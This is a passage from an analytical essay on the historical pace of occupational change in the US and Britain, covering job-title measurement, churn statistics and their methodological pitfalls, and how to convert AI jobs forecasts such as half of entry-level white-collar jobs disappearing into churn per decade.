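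Bessen's modern example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000. His figures predate most of the spread of mobile banking, so they don't show whether this growth lasted.

Partial automation can also shrink an occupation, either because customers don't buy much more when the price falls or because the work moves to another occupation. Before the 1980s, designers sketched a page, sent it to typesetters, marked corrections on the result and sent it back. Desktop publishing software let designers make the corrections themselves, and employment shifted from typesetters to graphic designers.

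Confusing the two kinds of automation has produced bad forecasts. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine-learning specialists, judged that 37 of 70 occupations could be fully automated with the technology of the time. The 37 included accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen pointed out three years later that none of them had been completely automated. This is evidence against that forecast, but it is weaker evidence about today's AI, which can do many tasks that the technology of 2013 could not.

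### Other ways for an occupation to disappear

Bessen says that "many" of the 271 occupations disappeared for reasons other than automation. Boardinghouse keepers lost their customers, as did telegraph operators when newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. He does not count the telegraph operators' case as automation because no machine took over their tasks. He also excludes self-service, such as airline ticket kiosks, where travelers do work that agents used to do. By that test, even the elevator operator's disappearance was not purely a case of automation, since passengers now press the buttons.

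These distinctions are useful for studying how automation works, but telegraph operators whose offices closed still lost their jobs. Bessen counted one occupation code in 271 eliminated by complete automation over sixty years, or about 0.06 percent per decade. His count does not measure how often occupations disappear from all causes, or even from all technological causes.

Bessen notes in a footnote that statisticians merge an occupation with others when it becomes too small, so he looked for every 1950 occupation that later lists had renamed or combined into a broader category. The Bureau can therefore drop an occupation from its list while several thousand people still do the work.

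Work can also disappear without any code disappearing, because many kinds of work never had their own code. ITIF reports that tens of thousands of boys and young men once set up pins in bowling alleys, until an automatic machine developed in the 1940s replaced them. Pinsetting appears to have been completely automated, but the 1950 list has no separate code for pinsetters, so Bessen's count could not include them. ITIF also lists 13 specialties in the phonograph-record industry of 1939, including the sieve gyrator, who crushed and sifted shellac. The census index can't show how many such specialties have disappeared, because old titles usually stay in it.

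### How researchers identify new titles

The economist Jeffrey Lin introduced the method for measuring new work in a 2011 article, *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*. He compared government lists of job titles to find the new ones for 1980 to 2000. Autor and colleagues extended the approach to eight decades, in three steps:

1. **Compare editions.** They use software that tolerates small differences in wording to compare each edition of the index with the one before it. Titles without a counterpart become candidates.
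2. **Remove relabeled titles.** They check the candidates by hand and discard those that only reword an old title or drop a gendered ending. "Software applications developer" doesn't count, for example, because "Software developer" was already in the index. A title has to add a specialization, a tool or method, or an educational requirement.
3. **Estimate employment.** They assume that a code's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of a code's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

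For 2018, they divided the number of titles added since 1940 by the total number in the index, adjusting for the few the Bureau had removed. The resulting share of employment in new titles was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. The overall share was 63 percent in the 2021 draft and about 60 percent in the published article.

The third step is the weakest. It would count 37 percent of today's car mechanics as doing new work, even if nearly all of them described themselves as "auto mechanic." Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, using confidential survey answers from about 18 million workers between 2011 and 2023. They matched each worker's description of their job to the closest title within the same occupation. By this measure, 18.3 percent of workers had titles introduced since 1970, compared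 with 32.8 percent when the older method is applied to the same titles.

The gap was widest in sales, where the older method put 45 percent of workers in new titles, compared with only 7 percent based on the workers' own descriptions. For technicians, the two methods nearly agreed, at 39 percent. The new measure is deliberately cautious because the researchers treated weak matches to new titles as old work and reclassified vague titles such as "Boat builder, not specified" as old.

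This casts doubt on the claim that most people now work in titles introduced since 1940. If the older method overstates that figure in the same proportion, the true share is about one-third. The overstatement could be smaller, since workers have had longer to move into titles from the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers can't check this directly yet, because the extensive code revisions of the 1970s prevent them from matching recent answers to titles added by 1970.

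The new data allow a rough comparison of eras. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had titles introduced in the previous two decades, or 3.6 percent per decade. The 18.3 percent with titles introduced since 1970 covers about five decades, or 3.7 percent per decade. Autor and colleagues warn that employment in new titles need not grow evenly over time, but the figures give no sign that new work has been arriving much faster or slower than before.

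Counting the titles is less informative. The 2026 study classifies 28,007 new titles, an average of about 3,200 per decade if they span 1930 to 2018. The number in any one decade depends heavily on how much staff time the Bureau had to revise its index. It added few titles in 1990 and 2010, then updated the index substantially in 2018. A chart of new titles by decade would therefore show two sharp drops that had little to do with the labor market. For this reason, Autor and colleagues study which occupations gain new titles in a decade rather than how many titles appear.

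### Where new work appears

From 1940 to 1980, new job titles appeared largely where jobs already existed, including in factories and offices. Since 1980 they have appeared mainly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. New professional work made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid work among college-educated workers, while new work in personal and health services made up for most of the decline among workers without a college education.

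The 2026 study shows the same shift in workers' own descriptions. The table gives each group's percentage of workers in new titles. The first column covers titles new since 1930, and the second covers those new since 1970.

| Occupational group | 1950 (%) | 2011–2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 26.1 | 6.1 |
| Clerical and administrative | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| Professionals | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Managers | 8.0 | 17.8 |
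| Technicians | 1.2 | 12.3 |
| Health and personal services | 12.2 | 15.8 |

To find out what role technology played, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The titles in the census index describe what an occupation produces, and a Labor Department dictionary describes the tasks its workers perform. They call a patent augmenting if it resembles the titles and automating if it resembles the tasks, and a patent can be both. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting because it matched the titles of workers in personal appearance services. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automating because it matched the tasks of mail handlers.

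Occupations with many augmenting patents also tend to have many automating ones, but only the augmenting patents had a clear effect on new titles. With other factors held constant, an occupation with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained about 2 percent more new titles in a decade. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmenting patents and shrank in those exposed to automating ones. To test whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers isolated the part of each decade's patenting that followed from breakthroughs twenty years earlier, and the results held. They also found signs that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while the gains from augmentation have not increased. They caution that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

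Bessen's results look more favorable to technology. He finds that average computer use raised an occupation's employment growth by about 1.7 percent a year, or about 0.45 percent after subtracting losses in competing occupations. He treats computer use as a measure of automation, but a computer can also improve what a worker produces. His estimate probably combines these two effects, which the patent study is meant to separate.

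Demand creates new job titles too. During the Second World War, the US government financed large factories in some counties and not in others. In 1940, the share of workers in new titles did not differ significantly between the two groups of counties. By 1950, it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. The typical share was around 7 percent.

### When a new title names old work

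Autor and colleagues acknowledge that new work is often a new specialty within an existing activity, or a niche that has found a larger market. People painted nails, poured wine and gave tattoos long before "Technician, fingernail," "Sommelier" and "Tattooer" entered the index.

The 2026 study used a language model to sort the new titles by origin. The model linked 55 percent of them to technology, but those titles accounted for only about a third of recent employment in new work. The other titles included conference planner and drama therapist. The share of workers in new titles is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs technology has created.

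Pay data suggest that new job titles reflect real differences in work. People in new titles earned about 1.8 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. For technology-linked titles added between 2000 and 2018, the difference was more than 9 percent. For those added in the 1970s it was close to zero, which fits the idea that employers pay extra for a new skill until enough people have learned it. The comparison can't fully rule out that more capable workers choose new kinds of work and would have earned more anyway. New titles go disproportionately to young and highly educated workers, so they may offer little to an older worker whose occupation is shrinking.

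### How fast single occupations have grown and shrunk

One can calculate average annual rates of change in employment for several occupations from ITIF's census figures. If an occupation goes from n₀ to n₁ workers in t years, the rate is (n₁ ÷ n₀)^(1/t) − 1.

| Occupation | Period | Change in number of workers | Average annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive engineers, conductors and brakemen | 1850–1860 | up almost 600% | about +21% |
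| Elevator operators | 1870–1950 | 497 to 114,473 | +7.0% |
| Elevator operators | 1950–1990 | 114,473 to almost none | about −11% |
| Travel agents | 2000–2015 | 180,000 to just over 90,000 | −4.5% |
| Data-entry clerks | 2000–2015 | down 41% | −3.5% |
| Mail carriers | 2000–2015 | down 3% | −0.2% |

The rate for elevator operators after 1950 is calculated from an assumed fall of 99 percent, because a fall to zero has no compound rate. With a fall of 95 percent, the rate would be about 7 percent a year. The starting figure of 497 is also uncertain. If it comes from a 1 percent sample of the census, it is based on about five respondents.

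ITIF uses elevator operators to argue that technology replaces workers slowly, since Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s and the occupation took another 70 years to disappear. But there were more operators in 1950 than ever before, so the entire decline happened in the last 40 of those years. During that decline, the number of operators fell more than twice as fast as the number of travel agents did after 2000.

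Averages over long periods can hide faster declines. There were more travel agents in 2015 than in 2010, so the occupation must have lost about half its workers between 2000 and 2010, or nearly 7 percent a year. Telephone operators, another occupation that automation reduced, declined by 5.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2015.

Other occupations shrank for more than one reason. The number of movie projectionists peaked at 31,000 in 1940. Television kept audiences at home in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the 1970s and 1980s multiplex theaters allowed one projectionist to run several screens. Lost demand and higher productivity both reduced the occupation, so attributing its decline to a single cause would be arbitrary. The number of railroad crew members has fallen in every decade since 1920 except the 1970s, partly because railroads became more efficient and partly because cars and trucks took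 their business.

Those cars needed repairs, and the number of automobile mechanics rose from almost none in 1910 to more than 1.8 million in 2000. It has fallen since then, and ITIF suggests this is because more reliable cars with electronic systems need fewer tune-ups.

### New occupations around AI

Official lists of occupations contain little about recent AI work. The index gained "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018, the year of the latest edition that Autor and colleagues used. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026) dates the last revision of the federal occupational classification's structure to 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

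Some researchers therefore look for new occupations in job advertisements. *Noise is Signal* (2026) searches for clusters of similar postings that don't fit established occupations. Its five strongest candidates from the third quarter of 2024 had no code in O*NET, the Labor Department's online database of occupations, and four of them had become stable clusters by early 2025. One was AI safety research. When the researchers searched O*NET for "AI safety researcher" in June 2026, the results included computer scientists, animal breeders and proofreaders. The official categories lag behind the job advertisements. However, the AI safety cluster contained only 87 postings, which is enough to detect a new specialty but too few to show that it employs many people.

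*NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* uses résumés from 2022 to 2026 to examine whether "AI practitioner" is becoming an occupation of its own or whether people in existing occupations are adopting AI as a tool. Popular statistics, such as LinkedIn's ranking of "AI Engineer" as the fastest-growing job title in 2025, can't settle this because some of those engineers may be software developers with a new title. If AI work becomes a separate occupation with its own code, its growth will eventually add to measured churn, but if it remains a specialty within software development, it will affect churn only by changing that occupation's size.

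Governments have also begun to name AI occupations. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes an official Indian roadmap from October 2025 that lists roles such as AI trainer and ethical AI specialist. The roadmap projects up to 4 million new AI-related jobs within five years, along with losses in routine technology and customer-service work. Those new jobs may not all be in new occupations. ITIF reports that the United States had 466,000 jobs related to mobile apps in 2012, up from zero in 2007, but many of the people in them were presumably programmers, designers and marketers, whose occupations already had codes.

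## Testing how far the rate depends on method

Deming and colleagues call 1990 to 2017 the most stable period in their record, and ITIF puts the slowest change after 2000. If this calm is real, anyone who forecasts rapid change has to explain why the next decade should differ so much from the last few. They have less to explain if the calm results from how researchers divide up years and occupations. Each test below varies one choice of method or looks at a kind of change that churn leaves out. The finding of slow change holds up in most of the tests for 2000 to 2019, but less well for the 1990s.

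### Window length

ITIF's final period, 2010 to 2015, lasts five years, while most of the others last ten, so the comparison here uses annual rates. With the 2010 categories, churn rose slightly, from 1.8 points a year in the 2000s to 2 points a year in the final period (10 percent over the five years). With the 1950 categories, it fell from 1.4 points a year to 1.2.

Dividing by the number of years only roughly corrects for the length of the window, and change still looks faster over short windows. The division assumes that every occupation keeps moving in the same direction at a steady pace. If construction loses a point of employment share in a recession and regains it in the recovery, two five-year windows would record two points of change, and one ten-year window would record none. Errors in the data also distort the comparison, because they don't build up over time. If errors alone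 produced 4 points of churn between any two surveys, they would add 0.8 points a year to a five-year window but only 0.4 to a ten-year one.

If occupations instead drift at random, churn grows with the square root of time. ITIF's 10 percent over five years would then correspond to about 14 percent over a decade rather than 20, and its 6 percent to about 8.5 percent rather than 12. Three of these four ten-year estimates are below ITIF's corresponding figures for the 2000s (18 and 14 percent), and all four are far below its figures for the 1960s, so the shorter last window does not explain the low recent churn.

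It matters more for two other comparisons. Deming and colleagues compare windows of 12 and 14 years, ending in 2022 and 2024, with ordinary decades. Converting to a ten-year rate lowers the 12-year figure by 9 to 17 percent and the 14-year figure by 15 to 29 percent, depending on the assumption. Churn in the window ending in 2024 was only slightly higher than in the one ending in 2022, so the annual pace probably did not rise in the last two years.

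The other comparison is with 1880 to 1900, which Deming and colleagues rank above every decade of the computer era. Farming's share fell by nearly 8 points over those twenty years, so churn was at least about 16 points, and the scale of their chart shows that it was below 22.5. If spread evenly, that is between 8 and 11 points per decade, compared with the Cleveland Fed's figure of 8.6 for 2005 to 2015. Occupational change may therefore have been hardly faster in the late nineteenth century than in the recent past, and the period may rank high mostly because the missing 1890 census makes it twenty years long. The comparison with 1940 to 1970 does not have this problem, because it uses three ten-year periods.

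### Number of categories

Merging two occupations never raises churn, and it lowers churn when a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. Two measurements of the same decade show the size of this effect. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, calculated a dissimilarity index of 7.75 percent for 2005 to 2015, using 371 detailed occupations that covered about 60 percent of employment. That corresponds to churn of 15.5 points, nearly twice the Cleveland Fed's 8.6 points for broader groups.

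A churn figure therefore means little without the list of occupations used to calculate it, but the ratio of churn in a recent period to churn in an earlier one can be compared across lists.

| Source and categories | 1960s | Recent period | Recent as a percentage of the 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2010 categories | 46 | 18 (2000s) | 39 |
| Economic Policy Institute, 1950 categories | 23.6 | 12.6 (2000s) | 53 |
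| Cleveland Fed, broad groups | 16.0 | 8.6 (2005–2015) | 54 |

The first ratio is probably too low, since the 1970 recoding seems to have inflated ITIF's figure for the 1960s. The other two show that churn fell by almost half, even though one uses far more categories than the other, so the slowdown after 2000 appears whichever of these methods is used.

The 1990s look calm only when occupations are sorted into broad groups. Deming and colleagues, who use 20 groups, place the decade among the calmest since 1880. The Economic Policy Institute's figures, which use detailed occupations, imply churn of 18.6 points, about the same as in the 1980s and 79 percent of the level in the 1960s. Using the 2010 categories, ITIF lists the 1990s with the 1960s and 1970s as the decades with the heaviest outright job losses. Much of the movement in the 1990s must have been between occupations in the same broad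 group.

Old category lists can hide this kind of movement. Deming and colleagues translate every census into the 1950 categories to calculate long-run shares. This leaves the modern group "Computer Occupations" empty, because they assign the residual professional category, which includes programmers, to engineering. Where a 1950 category covers several modern groups, they divide its workers among those groups in the proportions found in the 2000 census, so any shift between those groups in another decade disappears from the data.

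### Sampling noise

Most of these figures come from samples, and two random samples of an unchanged workforce will show some churn by chance. The amount can be calculated. Suppose a fraction p of all workers belongs to an occupation at both dates. The share found in a random sample of n workers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the difference between two such samples has a standard deviation √2 times as large. For normally distributed errors, the average size, ignoring signs, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. Each occupation therefore adds 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)) to churn on average. With K occupations of equal size, p is 1/K, and the total is

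Noise = 2√((K − 1)/(πn))

The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Workers in each sample | 20 equal groups | 400 equal occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 500,000 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Real occupations differ greatly in size, which lowers the noise, but samples usually include whole households, which raises it because members of a household often do similar work. Researchers also can't simply subtract the noise from measured churn, because it inflates churn mainly through occupations that barely changed. If an occupation has really grown a lot, a random error is about as likely to hide part of the growth as to exaggerate it.

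The samples are smaller for the decades with high churn than for those with low churn, so noise could exaggerate the contrast. Deming and colleagues use 1 percent samples for 1940, 1950 and 1970 and 5 percent samples for 1980, 1990 and 2000. But 1 percent of a workforce of 50 million is 500,000 people. In a sample of that size, noise would add less than a point to churn among 20 groups and about 3 points among 400 occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's figures fall by 14 points between the 1940s and the 2000s, much more than noise would add.

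Short-term measurements from the monthly Current Population Survey are much less reliable. The survey covers about 60,000 households, as vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2020) explain in *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*. Pooling twelve months of data helps less than twelve independent samples would, because the survey interviews the same household up to eight times. Two samples of 60,000 workers taken a year apart and sorted into 400 equal-sized occupations would show about 9 points of churn by chance alone, whereas real churn in the 2000s averaged about 1.3 points a year.

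### Farming

Farming once accounted for so much of churn that the calm might only mean few farmers were left to move. The available figures allow a rough estimate of churn without farming. The Economic Policy Institute's series implies average churn of 25.4 points per decade from 1940 to 1970. Deming and colleagues find that farming lost more than 13 points of share over those three decades, or about 4.4 points per decade. Subtracting farming's losses reduces churn to about 21 points. Other occupations had to gain what farming lost, and subtracting an equal amount of gains reduces it to 16.6, the least that churn among nonfarm workers could have been.

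The same subtraction gives about 17.5 points for the 1990s and 12 for the 2000s. Outside farming, occupational change may therefore have been as fast in the 1990s as in the postwar decades, but it was slower in the 2000s.

Little churn is left in the late nineteenth century once farming is removed. Total churn was less than 22.5 points, so the shrinking groups together lost less than 11.25 points of share in twenty years. Farming lost nearly 8 of those points, which leaves about 3.5 at most for the other shrinking groups.

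There is a good argument against removing farming at all. It is the clearest case in the record of machines replacing a large part of the workforce, and anyone who wants to know how fast that can happen should keep it in. A better way to stop its size from dominating is to measure each group's decline relative to its own starting share:

- **Farming** lost 20 to 25 percent of its share per decade between 1880 and 1980.
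- **Blue-collar production work** has lost about 20 percent per decade since 1970.
- **Office and administrative support** lost 12 percent from 2002 to 2012 and 22 percent from 2012 to 2022.

Deming and colleagues, who report these rates, conclude that the recent decline in office work does not quite match the earlier declines in farming and blue-collar work. This is true in percentage points of total employment, but relative to its own size, office work shrank about as fast after 2012 as farming did over the long run. The churn rate for the whole economy can be low even when one large group of occupations shrinks this fast.

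### Change inside occupations

*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) measured how work changed within occupations, which churn does not record. It used 7.8 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and counted how often words associated with five types of task, such as routine manual work and nonroutine analysis, appeared between 1950 and 2000. Mentions of routine manual tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.06 per 1,000 words, while mentions of nonroutine analytic tasks roughly doubled.

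They then separated changes within occupations from shifts between them:

T₁ − T₀ = Σ s₀(t₁ − t₀) + Σ (s₁ − s₀)t₁

T is the average frequency of a task's words across the economy, t is their frequency in one occupation's advertisements, and s is that occupation's employment share. The first sum measures how far the average would have moved if every occupation had kept its original share. The second measures the effect of changing shares. Across the five types of task, the first sum accounts for 88 percent of the change. The result was the same when the researchers used individual job titles instead of occupation codes, so it does not depend on broad categories.

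Their results by decade can be compared with churn. The last two columns of the table add up the sizes of the within-occupation changes for the five types of task, regardless of whether each was an increase or a decrease.

| Decade | Churn from Economic Policy Institute (points) | Task change within occupation codes (mentions per 1,000 words) | Task change within job titles (mentions per 1,000 words) |
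|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 25.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1960s | 23.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1970s | 26.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1980s | 18.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1990s | 18.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Task change was greatest in the 1990s, when churn was well below its postwar level. This simple sum gives more weight to tasks that advertisements mention often, and most of the figure for the 1990s comes from nonroutine analytic tasks. Mentions of routine cognitive tasks, such as bookkeeping, changed mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. Employers may also have changed how they wrote advertisements more than they changed the jobs, though Atalay and colleagues found no strong trend in the length of advertisements. Even with these weaknesses in the measure, the 1990s were not a calm decade for the content of work.

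Change looks slower in the following years. Freeman and colleagues compared workers' descriptions of their jobs around 2005 and 2015, using the surveys behind the Labor Department's O*NET database. For 222 of 244 job characteristics, change within occupations was larger than the effect of shifts in employment between occupations. But most changes were modest. The share of workers who reported a high degree of automation fell from 17.4 to 14.3 percent, and the share who often worked in a group or team rose from 74 to 80 percent.

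The finding that most change happened within occupations does not mean that this change was fast. Shifts between occupations had little effect partly because growing and shrinking occupations had similar characteristics on average. An occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its employment share changed over the next decade. Occupational change from 2005 to 2015 therefore still looks slow under this test, though change in the 1990s does not.

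### Movement by individual workers

Churn also misses workers who swap occupations with each other. Economists measure these moves as occupational mobility, the percentage of employed people who are in a different occupation from a year earlier. *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2008) found that it rose substantially between 1968 and 1997. This seems to contradict the idea that the labor market was becoming more stable in the 1990s.

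Coding errors look like job changes. If two coders read the same worker's description a year apart and choose different codes, the worker appears to have switched occupation. Vom Lehn and colleagues cite a study in which coders disagreed on 25 to 50 percent of job descriptions. In their example, an academic economist who describes teaching, research and administration could be coded as an economist, a college instructor or an education administrator.

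Kambourov and Manovskii estimated a correction for this problem in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same families over time. They based the correction for later years on a supplementary file with more accurate codes for the years before 1980. In *Occupational and Job Mobility in the US*, Moscarini and Thomsson used monthly data from 1979 to 2004, following each worker for four months and checking suspicious switches against the rest of the worker's history. For example, a person recorded as a cook, then a surveyor, then a cook again has probably been miscoded.

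Vom Lehn and colleagues found that estimates of annual occupational mobility from the Current Population Survey differ greatly by method. Comparing a worker's occupation codes from interviews a year apart gives mobility of 23 to 45 percent for 2018, depending on how detailed the categories are. Asking people in a single interview about their present and previous work gives 2 to 5 percent. In the second method, a person who reports the same employer and duties automatically gets the same code for both years, which removes most coding errors but misses some real changes. Since the 1990s, the first measure has risen while the second has fallen.

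Vom Lehn and colleagues estimated the true rate using workers for whom they had both measures. They assumed that errors in the two were unrelated after accounting for workers' characteristics, and then looked at how each measure was related to other changes in the worker's circumstances. They concluded that true mobility was about 70 percent higher than people reported in a single interview, a gap of 2 to 3 percentage points. The journal version, vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2022), finds that mobility has trended down, particularly since 2000, and that the apparent rise in the other measure came from worsening errors.

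This supports a calm period after 2000, but what happened earlier is still unsettled. For 1981 to 1997, the corrected rates are lower than those of Kambourov and Manovskii. In a 2012 article, they also warned that the survey's March data on switches are very noisy.

A gap of 2 to 3 points that equals 70 percent of the reported rate implies that about 5 to 7 percent of workers changed occupation each year. In the 2000s, the dissimilarity index was 6.3 percent for the whole decade. About as many people therefore switched in one year as the minimum needed to produce ten years of change in the job mix, which means that most switches cancel out in the totals.

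Low mobility can also be a bad sign for workers, however. After correcting for coding errors, vom Lehn and colleagues found that workers in occupations exposed to foreign trade were less likely to switch occupations than other workers. The researchers suggest that some of these workers may have been stuck in their jobs.

### Other countries

If technology available everywhere set the pace of change, other rich countries should show similarly slow change. The best long record comes from Britain, but it covers sectors, such as manufacturing and health care, rather than occupations. *Changing jobs* (Cominetti, Costa and colleagues, 2022) measured how far employment shifted between sectors over each ten-year period, using data from 1920 on. The pace peaked around the Second World War and again in the 1970s and 1980s, as manufacturing declined. By 2021 it had fallen to 7 percent of employment,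 about a third of its 1980s peak. The fall since the 1980s appears whether the economy is divided into 11, 21 or 81 sectors.

They add that the latest figure, although the lowest in the series, is not much below those for the late 1940s and the 1960s. On this reading, the recent pace is close to normal, and the faster change during wartime and the decline of manufacturing was exceptional.

The American slowdown has a parallel in Britain's sectors, but not clearly in its occupations. Consistent data on British occupations begin only in 1992, so ten-year comparisons start in 2002. The rate of occupational change stayed broadly stable over the next two decades, apart from a drop in 2011 that may be due to a new classification of occupations. That rate could still be low compared with the 1950s, but the data do not go back far enough to check.

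The timing also differs between the United States and Britain. Churn in the United States was already lower in the 1980s than in the three decades after 1940, while sectoral change in Britain reached a peak in the 1980s. Both countries had access to the same computers and machine tools, so national conditions must have affected the pace. Cominetti and colleagues mention financial deregulation, action against unions, technology and trade as likely influences in Britain.

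British workers, like American ones, have become less mobile. In 2000, 3.2 percent changed jobs each quarter, and 1.7 percent moved to a job in another sector. By 2019 these figures had fallen to 2.4 and 1.1 percent.

A more recent British analysis suggests that occupational change may have sped up. FE Week's *Our jobs market is changing faster than anyone expected* reports that change since 2022 has been up to three times as fast as projected for some groups, and that up to three million jobs in declining occupations could disappear, rather than the one million projected for 2035. These comparisons are with a forecast rather than the historical record, so they don't show that change is fast by past standards.

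Evidence from continental Europe is about tasks. Atalay and colleagues report that nearly all task change in West Germany from 1979 to 1999 took place within occupations. Freeman and colleagues cite a survey of 15 European Union countries in which most of the change in seven of eight job characteristics from 1995 to 2015 took place within occupations. Both results agree with the American evidence that churn doesn't capture much of the change in work, but neither shows whether churn itself slowed.

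### Causes other than technology

A drop in churn might reflect the end of wars, migrations or social changes rather than slower technological change. Deming and colleagues name mass migration from Europe, women's entry into paid work, rising education and falling employment among men, but do not separate their effects from those of technology.

Women's entry shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose men's and women's occupations stay exactly the same, but women's share of all workers rises. Each occupation's employment share then changes by the rise in women's share multiplied by the difference between the percentages of women and men who do that work. Churn is therefore

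C = Δw × Σ |f − m|

where Δw is the rise in women's share of all workers, and f and m are the shares of women and men in each occupation. If women's share rises by 5 points in a decade, and half of women would have to change occupation to match men's job mix, the sum is 1 and churn is 5 points. Those figures are only an illustration, but 5 points would be about a fifth of average churn from 1940 to 1970. No technology need have changed.

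Deming and colleagues note that women's share of both clerical and blue-collar work rose considerably in the 1950s and 1960s. Liu and colleagues (2025) find that, over two centuries, innovation consistently raised demand for occupations with more women, higher pay and higher educational requirements. Technological change may therefore have caused part of women's entry, so subtracting all of that entry could remove too much.

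Population growth and war added to churn in the same decades. According to ITIF, the United States gained 600,000 secondary-school teachers in the 1960s as the baby-boom generation reached high school. In the 1940s, wartime factories drew workers away from household service. In Britain, employment shifted between sectors as much during the Second World War as during the later decline of manufacturing.

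Migration affects how disruptive churn is as well as how large it is. Most jobs outside farming were in towns and cities, so the shift away from farm work required large numbers of people to move. Deming and colleagues point out that their measure does not capture this. A point of churn in 1900 probably involved more upheaval than one in 2000, when a clerk could often move to another office in the same city.

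Trade has the opposite effect on the comparison. ITIF assumes that trade caused half of the manufacturing job losses in the 2000s, a decade that already had low churn. Without trade, churn would probably have been even lower. Together, these causes don't change the measured slowdown, but they make it weaker evidence about technology. Some of the high churn at mid-century came from events that had little to do with machines, so technological change may have slowed less than churn did.

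### How many independent observations there are

Deming and colleagues have only 13 intervals to compare from 1880 to 2019, and the intervals are not independent. Each census ends one interval and begins the next, so an error in one census affects both. For example, if the 1940 census counted too few clerks, the data would show a false loss in the 1930s and a false gain in the 1940s.

The intervals are also not independent, because the same trends run through many of them. Farming declined in every decade from 1880 to 1970, and blue-collar work has declined since 1960. The three intervals after 1990 form one calm period, which could have a single cause. The American studies are not independent checks on one another either, since they draw largely on the same censuses.

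The number of comparable technologies is smaller still. Deming and colleagues compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions in many fields. The main ones in their account of American employment are steam power, electricity and computers, with the internal combustion engine as a possible fourth. Any base rate for how quickly such a technology changes the mix of occupations therefore comes from three or four overlapping cases.

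## Putting an AI jobs forecast into the same units as the record

Historical studies measure occupational change in points of churn per decade, but forecasts about AI use other units. One forecaster predicts the loss of half of a certain kind of job, another counts jobs created and displaced worldwide, and a third projects the size of each occupation ten years ahead. Comparing these forecasts with churn in the 1940s or the 2000s requires converting them to the same units, which often depends on assumptions the forecaster did not specify.

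### The steps of the conversion

1. Find out what the forecaster counted: tasks that AI could do, jobs displaced, jobs created, the net change in employment, or unemployment.
2. Note which workers the forecast covers (one country or the world, all jobs or only some) and over how many years.
3. Express the gains and losses as changes in each occupation's share of employment.
4. State where the displaced workers go, since their new jobs also change the shares.
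5. Calculate churn, scale it to ten years, and compare it with decades measured in similarly broad or detailed categories.

Suppose a group of occupations has a fraction a of all employment and loses a fraction f of its jobs. If everyone who loses a job finds one in an occupation outside the group, the group loses a × f of employment share and the other occupations gain the same amount:

C = 2af

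If none of them finds work, total employment also shrinks, to 1 − af of its former size. The group's share falls from a to a(1 − f) ÷ (1 − af). If all its occupations shrink at the same rate, churn is

C = 2af(1 − a) ÷ (1 − af)

If a group with 10 percent of employment loses half its jobs, the first formula gives churn of 10 points and the second gives 9.5. Churn is therefore almost the same whether all the displaced workers find new work or none do.

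If 10 points of churn take five years, the pace is 20 points per decade, but if the change then stopped, the total for the decade would be only 10. The figures below give the pace, because forecasters disagree about speed. The historical figures include change from every cause, while some forecasts cover only AI. In the 2000s, churn was 12.6 points by the Economic Policy Institute's figures. If ordinary change continued at that rate, total churn per decade could be as high as 12.6 points plus the churn forecast from AI. It would be lower if AI shrank occupations that were otherwise growing.

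### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He described this as a possibility, without giving a probability.

The conversion requires the share of employment in entry-level white-collar jobs. Workers' ages give a rough range for this share, which occupation codes can't provide because junior and senior accountants have the same code. According to 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, management, professional and office workers aged 20 to 24 made up 3.2 percent of all employed people, and those aged 20 to 34 made up 15.5 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, since many people in their late twenties still hold junior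 jobs. The higher figure includes experienced workers in their thirties, as well as nurses and teachers, who are outside the fields Amodei was mainly talking about. Neither figure includes sales workers.

The table assumes that half the jobs disappear in five years and that everyone who loses one finds work in an occupation outside the group.

| Assumed share of employment (%) | Jobs lost (% of employment) | Churn in five years (points) | Pace per decade (points) |
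|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 15.5 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

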